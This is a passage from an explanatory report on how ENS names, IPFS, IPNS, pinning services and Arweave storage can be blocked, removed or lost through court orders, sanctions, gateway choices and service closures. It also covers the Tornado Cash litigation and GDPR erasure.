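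At the time of the vote, ENS Labs still held some administrative roles in ENSv2 and planned to hand them to the DAO after launch. Until it does, an authority could order the company to use the powers those roles carry. The extent of these powers depends on the permissions in each contract, which anyone can inspect on the blockchain. ENS Labs had also planned to keep .eth names on Namechain, a separate network of its own, which would have created another dependence. The Block's *ENS Labs scraps Namechain L2, shifts ENSv2 fully to Ethereum mainnet* (2026) reported that the company dropped Namechain in February 2026.

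Courts can penalize a group even if it is governed by token-holder votes. In 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which ran a trading service. The regulator that sued had served the lawsuit through the group's help chat and online forum. The court imposed a penalty of about $640,000 and ordered the group's website shut down. A court that wanted ENS DAO to disable a name would have a harder task, because it would have to pressure enough large voters whose identities it knew.

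### Names with records outside Ethereum

ENS lookups start on Ethereum, but a standard called CCIP Read allows the records to be stored almost anywhere. The resolver contract returns a web address instead of the record. The user's software fetches the data from a server at that address, which ENS calls a gateway, and passes it back to a contract for checking.

What the check proves depends on how the name's owner set it up. Some resolvers require proof that the data matches the state of another blockchain, so the gateway operator can withhold an answer but can't forge one. Others accept any answer the operator has signed, so the operator can change a record at will. Either way, the name stops working if the gateway goes offline and no other gateway has the data. The gateway usually has an ordinary domain name, which a DNS registry can put on hold.

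Companies issue many names on this model. In 2024, ENS DAO's *ENSv2 Development Funding* counted over 3 million .eth names and another 20 million registered by companies such as Coinbase and Uniswap. Most of those 20 million are beneath a parent name that the company controls, so for most of the names counted, a company could receive an order.

The owner of an ordinary domain can also use it in ENS. This requires turning on DNSSEC, which signs DNS answers, and publishing a DNS record with an Ethereum address, as arachnid explains in *Upgrade DNSSEC support*. The name then works in wallets and other ENS software, but its security still comes from DNS. The domain's registry, such as Verisign for .com, can replace the name servers and signing keys and publish a different Ethereum address, which ENS will accept as genuine.

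| Name | Who besides the key holder can change or disable it |
|---|---|
| example.eth, with its records on Ethereum | The DAO, by changing what the Universal Resolver returns |
| shop.example.eth | The owner of example.eth, unless that owner has given up control |
| A name with records outside Ethereum | The gateway operator, or whoever runs the network that holds the records |
| example.com, used in ENS | The domain's registrar and registry; the DAO or Security Council, within ENS only |

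### Why an ordinary browser can't find a .eth name

ICANN's root zone has no entry for .eth, so an ordinary DNS lookup of example.eth fails. To reach the site, a visitor needs a browser or extension that can read ENS names, or a gateway such as eth.limo that gives the site an ordinary web address.

The operators of this kind of bridge can stop supporting a domain ending, as happened with Namecoin's .bit. Namecoin began in 2011 as a modified version of Bitcoin and recorded .bit names on its own blockchain. OpenNIC, a volunteer network of DNS servers, let people use those names without Namecoin software. By 2019, criminals were using .bit names to control malware, blocklists had started to include OpenNIC's servers, and some volunteers had received shutdown notices from their hosting companies. OpenNIC's members voted in July 2019 to drop .bit.

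The names remained on the Namecoin blockchain, and people who ran its software could still look them up. Namecoin's developers welcomed the decision because users of the bridge had to trust a server operator to give honest answers. But people who had relied on OpenNIC lost that way of reaching .bit sites, even though no authority had seized anything.

ICANN can also add an ending to its root that another naming system already uses. The gTLD Club (2026) spotted an application to ICANN for .bit, the ending Namecoin uses. If ICANN approves it, browsers will look up .bit names in a conventional registry unrelated to Namecoin. A private company is unlikely to get .eth the same way because ETH is the international three-letter code for Ethiopia, and ICANN's rules bar applications for those codes.

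Software that supports ENS still needs current Ethereum data. A user can get it by running a node, which requires a computer with a large, fast disk and a constant internet connection. Most people instead use an RPC provider, a company that runs nodes and answers queries from wallets and websites. The provider can refuse a query or return a false answer. Software can use Ethereum's data to check answers mathematically, but most wallets accept the answers without checking.

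Two incidents show how much depends on these companies, even when the blockchain is working normally. In March 2022 Infura, the default provider for the popular wallet MetaMask, cut off users in Venezuela while adjusting its systems to new sanctions, and later said it had applied the restrictions too broadly. Around the start of 2025, an outage with no legal cause occurred when Cloudflare closed a free service that Kubo, the main IPFS program, used by default for .eth lookups. planetable.eth's *Updating IPFS Configurations for ENS Resolution After Cloudflare Changes* (2025) explains that some users could not open .eth sites until they chose another service.

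### Tornado Cash and the limits of sanctions law

Tornado Cash has been the fullest test of American law against software of this kind. It is a set of Ethereum contracts that hide where money came from. Users deposit a fixed amount and later withdraw it to a fresh address, and observers can't tell which deposit funded which withdrawal. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which it said criminals had used to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to deal with the website tornado.cash or dozens of listed Ethereum addresses.

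The ordinary website soon went offline. GitHub removed the source code and suspended the developers' accounts, and the RPC providers Infura and Alchemy blocked requests to the contracts. The contracts kept running, because nobody had the power to stop them. Copies of the website also remained on IPFS, with an ENS name pointing to them.

Some of the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks began to leave out transactions involving the listed addresses. This could affect the owner of an ENS name, who needs a transaction to renew the name or change its records. On the worst day, in November 2022, about 79 percent of new blocks came through services that applied such a filter. If a fifth of blocks are unfiltered, a transaction waits about five blocks on average, or one minute. Filtering on that scale briefly delays an owner's update, but it would have to cover practically every block to stop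 one.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. The developers had permanently given up the ability to change the main Tornado Cash contracts in 2020, so no one could stop anyone from using them. The court concluded that the contracts were not property and that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning them.

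The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a month later the trial court barred it from enforcing the original listing again. The developers still faced criminal liability. A Dutch court had already sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two other charges.

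The ruling offers little protection to someone with an ENS name. A .eth name has an owner who can sell it and keep everyone else from changing it, so it would probably count as property under the court's test. The Treasury could put the name and its owner on the sanctions list. The entry on Ethereum would not change, but American companies would have to stop serving the name through their gateways and RPC servers. Under the ruling, courts can also still order an owner within their jurisdiction to give up the name.

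The court's reasoning fits ENS's original registry contract, which nobody can rewrite, but not the Universal Resolver, because the DAO can replace its code and the court treated contracts that someone still controls differently. A name whose owner has discarded the key is a harder case, and no appeals court seems to have considered one. The ruling interprets a single sanctions statute and binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

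If motherless.com had been a .eth name, there would have been no registry to receive the writ, and Texas would have had to pursue gateways and other companies one by one. That advantage depends on the owner staying out of the courts' reach. The firm behind Tern, the invented customs agent, has an office and signs contracts with its customers, so a local court could order it to change the name.

### How many names lead to a website

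Most people use ENS for payments. Xia and colleagues found about 180,000 active names in 2021, out of some 466,000 ever registered, and 67 percent of the record settings they examined were blockchain addresses. In a count from the same year, about 5,300 names, or roughly 3 percent of the active names, pointed to web content.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable recent count. In a 2025 draft of its plans for ENSv2, ENS put the total number of names at 1.6 million. That is about half the 2024 figure for .eth names alone, which may include names that had already expired. If 3 percent of the 1.6 million names led to websites, that would be about 48,000 names. But many people bought names in 2021 and 2022 to resell them or receive payments, so the true figure could be much lower.

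Buytaert left dries.eth alone for two years and found it still working in 2024. That is encouraging, but the site was a single static page, and its file depended on companies that kept copies for free. Depending on companies for storage is common. *The Cloud Strikes Back* (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023) found that a handful of large cloud companies stored most of the IPFS content that ENS names pointed to.

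## What keeps a file available on IPFS, and who can remove it?

An ENS record that points to a file on IPFS is useful only while somebody's computer holds the file and answers requests for it. Many publishers pay a pinning service, a company that keeps files on IPFS for its customers. A court can order that company to drop a file, but the company can't delete copies that other people hold. How hard a file is to remove therefore depends mostly on how many independent holders it has, and IPFS doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep a copy.

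### Publishing a file

Publication starts on the publisher's own computer, where IPFS software computes the CID. A file of 1,024 kilobytes gives four chunks of the default size, each with a CID of its own, and the software then makes a fifth block that lists those four CIDs:

```
c1 = CID(chunk 1)    c2 = CID(chunk 2)
c3 = CID(chunk 3)    c4 = CID(chunk 4)
root CID = CID( list of c1, c2, c3, c4 )
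```

The publisher gives readers only the root CID. Changing one byte of chunk 3 changes c3, which changes the list and therefore the root. Different holders can supply different blocks, but a reader can rebuild the file only if every block has a holder.

According to Trautwein and colleagues, a CID has four parts: a prefix for the text encoding, a version number, a code for the data format, and the hash, labelled with its length and the function that produced it. None of them identifies the publisher or a location. But the root CID depends on how the software splits the file, so the same photograph split into chunks of a different size gets a different address.

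At this stage nobody else can find the file. The publisher's node (a computer running IPFS software) has to announce that it has a copy by adding a *provider record* to a distributed hash table (DHT), an index split into small parts across thousands of nodes. The record links the CID to the node's identifier, a hash of its public key.

Arithmetic decides which nodes store a given record. The software hashes CIDs and node identifiers into numbers of 256 bits and measures the distance between two numbers with XOR, an operation that compares them bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. With four-bit numbers:

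```
1011 XOR 1001 = 0010 = 2
1011 XOR 0011 = 1000 = 8
```

A CID at 1011 is therefore closer to a node at 1001 than to one at 0011. The publisher's node sends its record to the 20 nodes closest to the CID. Those nodes store the record but not the file, and their operators do not choose which records they store.

Under the default settings in 2022, index nodes deleted a provider record after 24 hours, and the holder's node sent a new one every 12 hours to the 20 nodes that were then closest. A holder who went offline for good dropped out of the index within a day.

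An authority could in theory order the 20 index operators to delete a record, but the operators may be in many countries, and the set changes as nodes come and go. A technical attack is more plausible. Someone who runs enough nodes close to a CID can receive its records and withhold them from readers. Balduf and colleagues cite research on attacks of this general kind.

### Fetching and checking it

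A reader's node first queries the nodes it is already connected to, usually a few hundred. If none of them has the file, it searches the index, starting with the three nodes it knows of whose identifiers are closest to the CID. Each returns either a provider record or the addresses of closer nodes, and the search continues until it finds a record. The reader's node may then need a second lookup to get the holder's network address from its identifier.

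The reader's node then connects to the holder, requests the blocks, hashes each one and compares the result with the CID. It rejects any block that doesn't match, so a holder can refuse to serve a file but can't substitute another version undetected. In Trautwein and colleagues' tests, three quarters of half-megabyte retrievals from Europe took less than two seconds, including the search.

Investigators can use the index too. Anyone who has a CID can look up which nodes are listed as holding the file and, in many cases, their IP addresses. An internet provider may be able to identify a customer from an IP address. Balduf and colleagues collected the provider records for 5.6 million CIDs in four weeks. A node behind a home router often advertises the address of a relay, a publicly reachable node that forwards connections to it, so its record may not include its own address.

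Balduf and colleagues were more worried about a newer kind of index, which runs entirely in the cloud and returns results faster than the shared index, the DHT. If a single company controls such an index, a government can press that company to block a CID. They recommended keeping the DHT as a fallback.

### Garbage collection and pinning

By default, a node that downloads a file keeps a temporary copy and announces itself as another provider. A popular file therefore gains providers as people read it, but most of them did not deliberately choose to host it and may not continue.

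*Pinning* a file instructs an IPFS node to keep its blocks, and *garbage collection* deletes blocks that aren't pinned. In an older tutorial, *Lesson: Making sure that a file persists in your IPFS Repository*, an unpinned file stays readable until the user runs the garbage collector, after which the same request fails. When the user pins a file and runs the collector again, the file survives.

A pin keeps a file only on the node where somebody set it, and that node's operator can remove the pin at any time. A file disappears from the network when its last holder unpins it and clears the space, or just switches off the computer, even if nobody decided to delete it from the network. Balduf and colleagues collected traffic logs in which the great majority of CIDs appeared on only one to three days, and concluded that people were using IPFS more to transfer files than to store them.

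A file that disappears from IPFS can also come back. If someone finds a copy on an old disk and adds it again with the same settings, it gets the same CID, and every old link to it works again. The Kubo program doesn't run garbage collection automatically unless the operator turns it on, so a person who opened a file once may still be serving it months later.

### IPNS, an address for a file that changes

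Like an ENS record, the InterPlanetary Name System (IPNS) can point readers to the current version of a page, but it needs no blockchain or fee.

An IPNS address is derived from a public key. The publisher uses the matching private key to sign a record containing the current CID, a sequence number and an expiry time. The publisher's node then sends this record to the index. A reader's software fetches the record, checks the signature against the address and requests the content identified by the CID. If the software finds two valid records, it uses the one with the higher sequence number.

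Redirecting an IPNS address requires a signature made with its private key, so no registry can do it, and neither can a publisher who has lost the key. As with an ENS name, a court that can reach the key holder can order them to sign a new record.

The signed record also needs regular republishing. Index nodes discard IPNS records after 48 hours, and Kubo by default sends a fresh one every four hours. If the publisher's only node is off for three days, the address may stop working even though other people still hold the page. Anyone can resend the last signed record without the key, but only until the expiry time written in it. The publisher can set a distant expiry date so that supporters can keep the address working for longer, but some readers may then get an old version.

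An ENS record can hold an IPNS address instead of a CID. The owner then avoids paying Ethereum's transaction fee for each edit but has to keep the IPNS record available. Some publishers give that job and the IPNS key to a hosting company, which can then redirect the address if ordered to. A third method, DNSLink, puts the CID or IPNS address in the DNS records of an ordinary domain, so the registry can again disable the link.

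### What an order to a pinning service achieves

Pinner, a company that sells IPFS pinning, tells investigators what they can expect from it. According to Pinner's *Law Enforcement Guide*, last updated in May 2026, it can unpin a file. With valid legal process it can also disclose:

- the customer's name, email address and billing records;
- IP addresses from the account's activity;
- every CID the account has pinned or unpinned, with the times.

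According to the guide, anyone with a CID can fetch the file from IPFS without Pinner. Police therefore don't need the company's help to read a file, and other readers may not either.

The disclosure may matter more than the unpinning, because the service's records connect a CID, which doesn't itself identify a publisher, to an account. A court can then give orders to the person behind that account. Pinner notifies customers of legal requests unless the law forbids it. It accepts orders from American authorities, while foreign authorities have to go through international legal assistance channels.

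Pinner's other product stores encrypted files on a different network, Sia, and the company says it can't read them unless someone gives it a link containing the key. Files on IPFS lack this protection unless the publisher encrypts them first.

Pinning services can also act without any order. Storacha, which has since closed, had *Terms of service* that allowed it to refuse or remove any content, block uploads and suspend accounts if it reasonably believed a customer had broken the terms. Pinata, another pinning service, presents being able to remove files from its nodes as an advantage because it lets companies comply with regulations.

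After a file is unpinned, its blocks stay on the service's disks until the next clean-up, and the service's nodes may keep serving them unless the company also blocks requests. Storacha warned that files typically remained on its systems for at least 30 days and that other nodes might keep copies indefinitely. It advised customers not to upload anything they might later need to delete permanently.

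### One pinning service and two volunteers

Suppose a publisher's file has three holders, each with a complete copy. A pinning service is online 99.9 percent of the time, and two volunteers run nodes on home computers that are each online 60 percent of the time, independently of each other. A reader can get the file unless all three are offline at once:

```
before the order:  1 − (0.001 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.99984
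after the order:   1 − (0.4 × 0.4)         = 0.84
```

The numbers are invented, but they show how uneven the contributions of three "copies" can be.

| Situation | Chance that a reader finds the file | Time offline in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All three holders serve it | 99.98% | 1.4 hours |
| The service drops it under an order | 84% | 58 days |
| One volunteer then gives up | 60% | 146 days |
| Both volunteers give up | 0% | All year |

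The order doesn't change the CID, so an ENS record containing that CID still points to the right file. For up to a day, some readers' software may waste time trying to fetch the file from the service because of its old provider record. After that, the index lists only the volunteers.

The 84 percent figure is probably too high. Two volunteers in the same time zone who both switch off their computers at night are often offline together, and if their hours coincide exactly, the file is available only 60 percent of the time. The volunteers are also easier to find now that they are the only holders left in the index. If both are within the court's reach, two more orders could remove the last indexed copies.

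Each reader who downloads the file may become a new holder. An order that attracts attention could leave the file with more copies than before, if some of the new holders pin it. The court can also order the publisher, whose name the service has disclosed, to stop serving the file and perhaps to ask the volunteers to do the same, but the publisher cannot delete the volunteers' copies.

### How much of IPFS ran in the cloud

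Two studies disagree widely on how much IPFS depends on cloud companies. Trautwein and colleagues estimated in 2022 that less than 3 percent of its nodes were in the cloud, while Balduf and colleagues put the share at almost 80 percent in 2023.

The later team crawled the index 101 times between 18 April and 26 May 2023, contacting each node to get its list of other nodes. Each crawl found about 25,800 nodes on average, and about 18,000 of them responded. The team matched IP addresses to a database of cloud companies. For 28 days, it also took a daily sample of 200,000 requested CIDs and looked up who held them.

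| What Balduf and colleagues measured in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Index nodes in the cloud | 79.6% |
| Index nodes at the three largest cloud companies | 51.9% |
| Sampled CIDs with at least one holder in the cloud | Nearly 95% |
| Sampled CIDs with at least half their holders in the cloud | 91% |
| Sampled CIDs with holders only in the cloud | 23% |

The two teams disagree mainly because they counted different things. Trautwein and colleagues pooled all the IP addresses they had seen over many crawls, while Balduf and colleagues counted the nodes in each crawl and averaged the results. Home connections change address often, but rented servers usually don't. If a network had just two nodes, a cloud server with a fixed address and a home computer that got a new address every day, the pooled list after 30 days would have one cloud address and 30 home addresses. The cloud's share would be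 about 3 percent, although half the network was in the cloud each day.

The counting method explains only part of the gap. When Balduf and colleagues applied the older method to their own data, they got 39.9 percent, still far above 3 percent. They attribute the rest to the number of crawls, because each added crawl brings in more home addresses. The 2022 study pooled 464,000 addresses and the 2023 study only 86,000, so their explanation is plausible, but the network may also have changed between the studies. Protocol Labs, which employed several of the 2022 researchers, also helped fund the 2023 study, which makes its less flattering result more credible.

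The 2023 count is more useful for deciding where to send a removal order, because it describes the machines running at a given moment. But it doesn't mean that three companies could easily remove a chosen file from half the network. A cloud company can switch off a server it rents to a pinning service, but it usually doesn't know which CIDs are on that server, while the pinning service does.

The figures for holders bear more directly on removal. About 77 percent of the sampled CIDs had at least one holder outside the cloud, but this may overstate the files' independence from cloud hosts. The team sampled files that people had requested that same day, and a node that downloads a file announces itself as a provider, so some of those holders were probably readers with temporary copies. The team also counted every node behind a home router as outside the cloud, although about 80 percent of these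 nodes relied on a relay in the cloud. About 1 percent of the holders appeared in roughly 90 percent of the provider records.

The network itself was hard to break up. In a simulation, the team removed 90 percent of the nodes at random, and 96 percent of those left could still reach one another. When the team removed the best-connected nodes first, it had to remove about 60 percent before the network fell apart completely. This resilience helps keep the index available, but it can't keep a file available once the only node holding it is gone.

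All of these numbers are from spring 2023. The storage platforms nft.storage and web3.storage were then two of the largest publishers of provider records, and both have since had problems.

### The closures of 2026

NFT.Storage offered free storage for the images and data behind NFTs, which are blockchain tokens that often represent digital art. In April 2025, NFT.Storage (2025) announced that it was winding down because its way of funding the archive had not worked. Storacha, the successor to web3.storage, was managing the original free product. NFT.Storage promised that existing files would stay available but warned that retrieval might become slower and less reliable.

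Storacha also closed in 2026. Its terms had promised 90 days' notice by email so customers could move their files to their own nodes or to another service. The company also placed copies on Filecoin, a network where storage providers keep data for a fixed period under a paid deal. The terms left customers to renew those deals themselves if the service ended, so the Filecoin copies gave them more time but not permanent storage.

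Fleek, which combined web hosting, pinning and name management in one product, ended its hosting on 31 January 2026 to focus on AI. Its partner Filebase, another pinning service, built a tool that imported customers' pinned CIDs. *Migrating IPFS Project Websites from Fleek to Modular Infrastructure* (2026) describes how Shipyard, a company that maintained much of the IPFS software, moved more than 15 of the IPFS project's own sites off Fleek, including its home page and documentation. Shipyard put ordinary web copies on GitHub and pinned the IPFS copies on its own machines. It wrote that anyone who relies on one outside service inherits "their business risk". Shipyard later lost its funding from Protocol Labs and set 30 September 2026 as the last day of its IPFS work, as Wood and Schmahmann announced in *The end of IPFS at Shipyard* (2026).

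The Ethereum company Infura had been winding down its pinning service for longer. New customers could no longer join, and only accounts active in late 2024 still had access, according to MetaMask's *How to pin IPFS files on Infura*. According to a notice in MetaMask's *IPFS*, uploads and pinning would end on 3 August 2026 and all access would end on 15 August. The notice told customers to export their CIDs and pin the files elsewhere before then.

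After that, the CID for a customer's file still worked if another node held every block, though links through Infura's own gateways did not. If Infura had the only copy on IPFS, the CID stopped working. Filecoin's *Infura's IPFS Service is Shutting Down August 15, 2026* (2026) warned that a block Infura stopped serving "can't be recovered afterwards". Filecoin was recruiting Infura's customers, and its warning holds only for blocks that nobody else had kept.

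The same post explains that if customers downloaded a file in the ordinary way and uploaded it to another service, that service might cut it into different chunks and give it a new root CID. ENS records and links with the old CID would then no longer lead to the file. To keep the old CID, a customer had to export the original blocks and their structure.

None of these closures needed a court order, and each affected every customer of the service, whereas an order usually concerns particular files or accounts. For Tern, the invented customs agent, such a closure would be a bigger everyday risk than a court order. Its page and registration file are small, so the firm could keep the original blocks, run its own node and pay a second service. If it relied on one service and missed the closing notice, tern.eth could keep pointing to a page that no computer serves.

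## Does paying once for permanent storage on Arweave put a file beyond removal?

Paying for storage on Arweave makes a file hard to remove, but no rule requires anyone to keep it. An IPFS file lasts only while somebody pays or volunteers to pin it. Arweave users instead pay a single fee, most of which goes into a common fund that pays computer owners to store the network's data. Neither the uploader nor the company behind Arweave can delete the file from those computers, but each owner can delete it from their own computer and lose almost nothing.

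### How miners prove they hold old data

*Arweave*, by Williams, Diordiiev and colleagues, describes the original design of the weave, the Arweave network's whole store of data. Each new block linked to the block before it and to a *recall block*, an earlier block picked unpredictably. Miners compete to add blocks and earn rewards in Arweave's token, AR. In the original design, a miner without the recall block's data could not compete in that round, so miners who kept more old blocks could compete more often.

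The current design tests smaller pieces of data much more often. Williams, Kedia and colleagues (2023), in *Arweave*, a later paper with the same main title, describe how it works:

1. As on IPFS, the uploader's software reduces a file's 256-kilobyte chunks to a single hash. It sends this hash to the network in a signed transaction, along with the fee.
2. A miner adds the transaction to a block. New blocks appear about every two minutes, and other miners then copy the chunks.
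3. About once a second, a calculation that extra machines can't speed up produces a new value. Together with the miner's own address, this value selects 400 chunks in each 3.6-terabyte section that the miner stores. It also selects a second group of 400, which can be anywhere in the weave.
4. The miner hashes the selected chunks. If a result passes a threshold, the miner publishes a new block with the chunk and a short proof of where it belongs. Other nodes can check the proof without storing the rest of the data.

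A dishonest miner might keep one copy and claim to have several. To prevent this, the network makes miners encrypt every copy with a key that depends on their mining address, a step called packing. Packing takes so much computing that in 2023, creating an encrypted chunk each time the network tested it cost about 19 times as much as keeping it on disk.

Miners also earn more per disk as they approach a full copy, because they are more likely to have the second group of chunks. Under the 2023 formula, a miner with half the weave got 37.5 percent of the chances of a miner with all of it. In a newer Arweave guide, the second group accounts for 40,000 of a full miner's 40,400 chances per second, so half the weave now gives about a quarter of the chances.

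These rewards depend on how much data a miner stores, so deleting one file hardly reduces them. A full copy of the weave came to 373 terabytes in November 2025, according to Arweave's *Getting Started*. A miner who deletes a 10-megabyte file from a full copy loses about one part in 37 million of the data and roughly twice that share of the rewards. For a miner who earns $100,000 a year, the loss is about half a cent a year.

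The original design gave rare files some extra protection. When a rarely stored recall block came up, the few miners who had it faced less competition, so storing data that others had dropped paid better. The current design gives each miner separate tests based on the miner's address, so a miner earns no more for storing a rare chunk than for storing a common one.

### What a single payment covers

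Paying once for endless storage is possible if the cost of storage keeps falling. Suppose storing a file costs c in the first year, and the cost falls by a fraction r every year. The total cost S is:

```
S = c + c(1 − r) + c(1 − r)² + c(1 − r)³ + …
```

Everything after the first c is the same sum multiplied by (1 − r), so:

```
S = c + (1 − r)S
rS = c
S = c / r
```

| Yearly fall in cost | Total cost of endless storage |
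|---|---|
| 38.5% | 2.6 times the first year's cost |
| 30% | 3.3 times |
| 5% | 20 times |
| 0.5% | 200 times |
| None | No finite sum is enough |

Arweave's developers estimated that storage costs had fallen over 50 years by an average of 30.57 percent a year in the early paper and about 38.5 percent in the later one. The protocol's price assumes a much smaller fall. Arweave's *Protocol*, part of its current documentation, says that uploaders pay for 200 years of storage at present prices and that a fall of 0.5 percent a year is enough to sustain the fund indefinitely. These two figures express the same assumption. If the first year of storage costs c, the uploader pays 200c. After that year, 199c remains and the next year's storage costs 0.995c, so the fund can again pay for 200 years at the new price.

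The price covers 20 copies, so an uploader pays about 4,000 times the annual cost of storing one copy. Permaweb Journal, a publication of the gateway network AR.IO, reports that around 5 percent of the payment goes to miners immediately and the rest goes to the fund, which Arweave calls the endowment.

The endowment holds no separate balance for each file. The network calculates the cost of storing 20 copies of the whole weave at current rates, subtracts what miners already receive in new tokens and transaction fees, and pays them the difference from the endowment. New tokens will contribute little from now on. About 65.65 million of the maximum 66 million AR were in circulation by June 2026, according to Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026).

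The payment for a file would last 200 years if storage costs stopped falling now, and less if they rose. A 50-year average can also hide long periods of slower decline, and disk prices have fallen more slowly since about 2010. Even so, Arweave's assumed decline of 0.5 percent a year leaves a wide margin.

The value of the token is a bigger worry. The endowment holds AR, while miners pay for disks and electricity in ordinary money. If AR lost 90 percent of its value and stayed there, money meant to last 200 years at current costs would last 20. Storage costs would then have to fall by 5 percent a year for the fund to last forever, or by 50 percent a year after a 99 percent loss. A 90 percent loss is plausible, since AR lost more than that in dollar value between November 2021 and the end of 2022.

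The protocol can charge new uploaders more AR after such a fall, but it can't charge earlier uploaders the difference. New payments would help cover old files because all uploaders share one fund, but only while people keep uploading. Blockworks lists weak demand, departing miners and unexpected storage costs among the risks to long-term preservation.

### What miners may refuse to store

Arweave does not require miners to store any particular data, and it describes this as a way to support different content policies without a central moderator. Miners can give their software a blocklist of transactions whose data they don't want. They can write the list themselves or subscribe to someone else's, which the software updates automatically.

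Arweave's *Transaction Blacklist* recommends that miners use a content policy to avoid storing material that may be illegal in their country. They can create one with a tool called Shepherd, or load a ready-made filter from the Arweave team for sexual and other sensitive material.

Authorities can approach whoever maintains a shared list. The company that develops Arweave, Minimum Spanning Technologies, is registered in England, according to Blockworks. If an English court ordered it to add a file to the team's list, every miner who subscribes to the list could stop storing the file without receiving an order. The effect would depend on how many miners subscribe, and there doesn't seem to be a public count. The company has no known administrative key for deleting the file from other people's disks.

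The early paper also described how miners could keep a file out of the weave. A miner's software would check each incoming transaction against the miner's policy and reject any new block that contained a forbidden one. The network would then split briefly, until one side added blocks faster and the other adopted its chain. Miners with most of the network's mining power could therefore vote to exclude a file. Even if a file passed this vote, miners could later change their policies, scan their disks and delete it. The 2023 paper describes miners' individual choices but no such vote.

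Much of the confusion about permanence comes from treating a reward as a guarantee.

| What the protocol pays for or rewards | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|
| Storing as much of the weave as possible | That anyone keeps a particular file |
| Separately encrypted copies | That the copies have different owners or are in different countries |
| Enough storage for 20 copies, on average | That every file has 20 copies |
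| Proof that a miner can read a chunk | That the miner will send it to a member of the public |

Arweave miners have some reason to share data, because many of them favor peers who have shared with them. But the mining reward does not depend on answering readers' requests.

### AR.IO gateways and their names

Most readers reach Arweave files through a gateway and never connect to a miner. AR.IO is a network of gateways run by separate operators. It has a naming system, the Arweave Name System (ArNS), which links a readable name to a file's transaction ID. As with ENS, the name's holder can point the name to a newer version of the file, while the old version stays at its original ID.

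According to AR.IO's *Content Moderation*, every gateway operator may block any file, ArNS name or address that breaks the gateway's own policy or local law. A block affects only that operator's gateway. If an operator blocks a name, the gateway stops serving whatever the name points to, even if the holder later points it elsewhere. The operator has to block each name beneath the blocked one separately.

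A mistaken block may take a while to remove. In May 2026, operators could block a file with a simple request to the gateway, but to unblock it they had to delete an entry from the gateway's database by hand. AR.IO had a simpler method for unblocking names.

An August 2025 version of *Content Moderation* warned that "overly restrictive content policies" could make a gateway less likely to receive rewards. The warning probably reflected how AR.IO chose which gateways to pay. Gateways tested one another by checking whether each returned the right content for a sample of names, so a gateway that blocked many names was more likely to fail. The warning was gone from the page by May 2026, but that doesn't show that AR.IO changed the reward rules, and an operator who fails enough tests might still lose income. Blocking a handful of files under a court order would rarely affect a test.

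### Does the evidence support the word "permanent"?

No independent study seems to have measured how many copies of a typical Arweave file exist or how many people control them. *IPFS and Friends* (2021), a survey of peer-to-peer storage networks, called research on Arweave "at most sparse", and there is still nothing comparable to the measurements of IPFS by Balduf and colleagues. *Walrus* (2025), a paper about a competing network, tested Arweave's speed but not how long its files last. Arweave took 35 to 38 minutes to confirm that it had stored files from 10 kilobytes to 135 megabytes in size.

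An early paper by Arweave's developers put the replication rate above 97 percent, but the weave was much smaller then. Their 2023 paper shows how anyone can estimate the network's total storage from public blocks, because miners with more data find valid blocks faster. In its example, a miner claims to have 20 copies of a dataset and produces proofs at the expected rate for two weeks. The chance of doing that with 19 copies or fewer is about one in four million.

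That is a strong test of how much data miners hold in total. It can't show how many copies of one file exist, because a miner who has deleted the file passes at practically the same rate. Permaweb Journal says at least 20 independent nodes store each upload, but the protocol only charges for 20 copies and can't check that different people own them.

Mining could be highly concentrated, since one company could keep 20 full copies of the weave in a single building. A 16-terabyte disk holds four sections of the weave, so in November 2025 a full copy needed about 26 disks and 20 copies needed about 520. A newcomer would need more than 34 days to download the weave, even at one gigabit per second. According to Arweave, most miners combine several machines to cover the whole weave, so a count of nodes would overstate the number of separate operators. The public data can't rule out that a few operators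 dominate Arweave, though none of this proves that they do.

Some data on Arweave is missing. An uploader can register a file and pay for its space before sending all of the chunks. If the upload fails partway and is never resumed, the blockchain has a valid record of a file that nobody can read. Arweave acknowledges gaps where users have bought storage but not yet filled it, and its *Syncing and Packing* says that missing chunks may come online later. A confirmed payment doesn't show that the complete file is there, so a publisher has to download all of it to be sure.

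Readers can also lose access while every copy is intact. Many applications send all their requests to one gateway, arweave.net. In March 2026, AR.IO handed the gateway back to Forward Research, another team in the Arweave project. During the handover, pages loaded slowly and some requests timed out. Files seemed to be disappearing to users of those applications, although the stored data was unaffected.

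There doesn't appear to be a documented case of an order removing an Arweave file from every miner. This is weak evidence of permanence, because miners do not publish lists of what they have deleted and few people would notice if an obscure file disappeared.

Arweave's developers define "permanent" more modestly than the word suggests. The 2023 paper says they built the network to store data "for the maximum possible term". In the early paper, Williams and colleagues did not expect the network to produce blocks forever. They expected a better storage system to absorb the weave eventually, and people to preserve the data after the payments end because they value it. The 2023 paper adds that anyone can release a new version of the protocol and argues that whoever did so would usually have a financial reason to bring the old data along. Both predictions are reasonable, but a successor could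 leave out a file that had become a legal burden, and the person who paid for it would have no contract to enforce.

### Files that the law requires someone to delete

An uploader can't delete a file from Arweave. *Towards the Blockchain Massive Adoption with Permissionless Storage* (2024) treats this as a limitation, since users have to pay for a lifetime of storage even if they need less. Being unable to delete a file becomes a legal problem when it contains personal data or unlawful material.

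The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain situations, such as when they withdraw consent and no other legal ground for using the data remains. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The duty to erase falls on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data.

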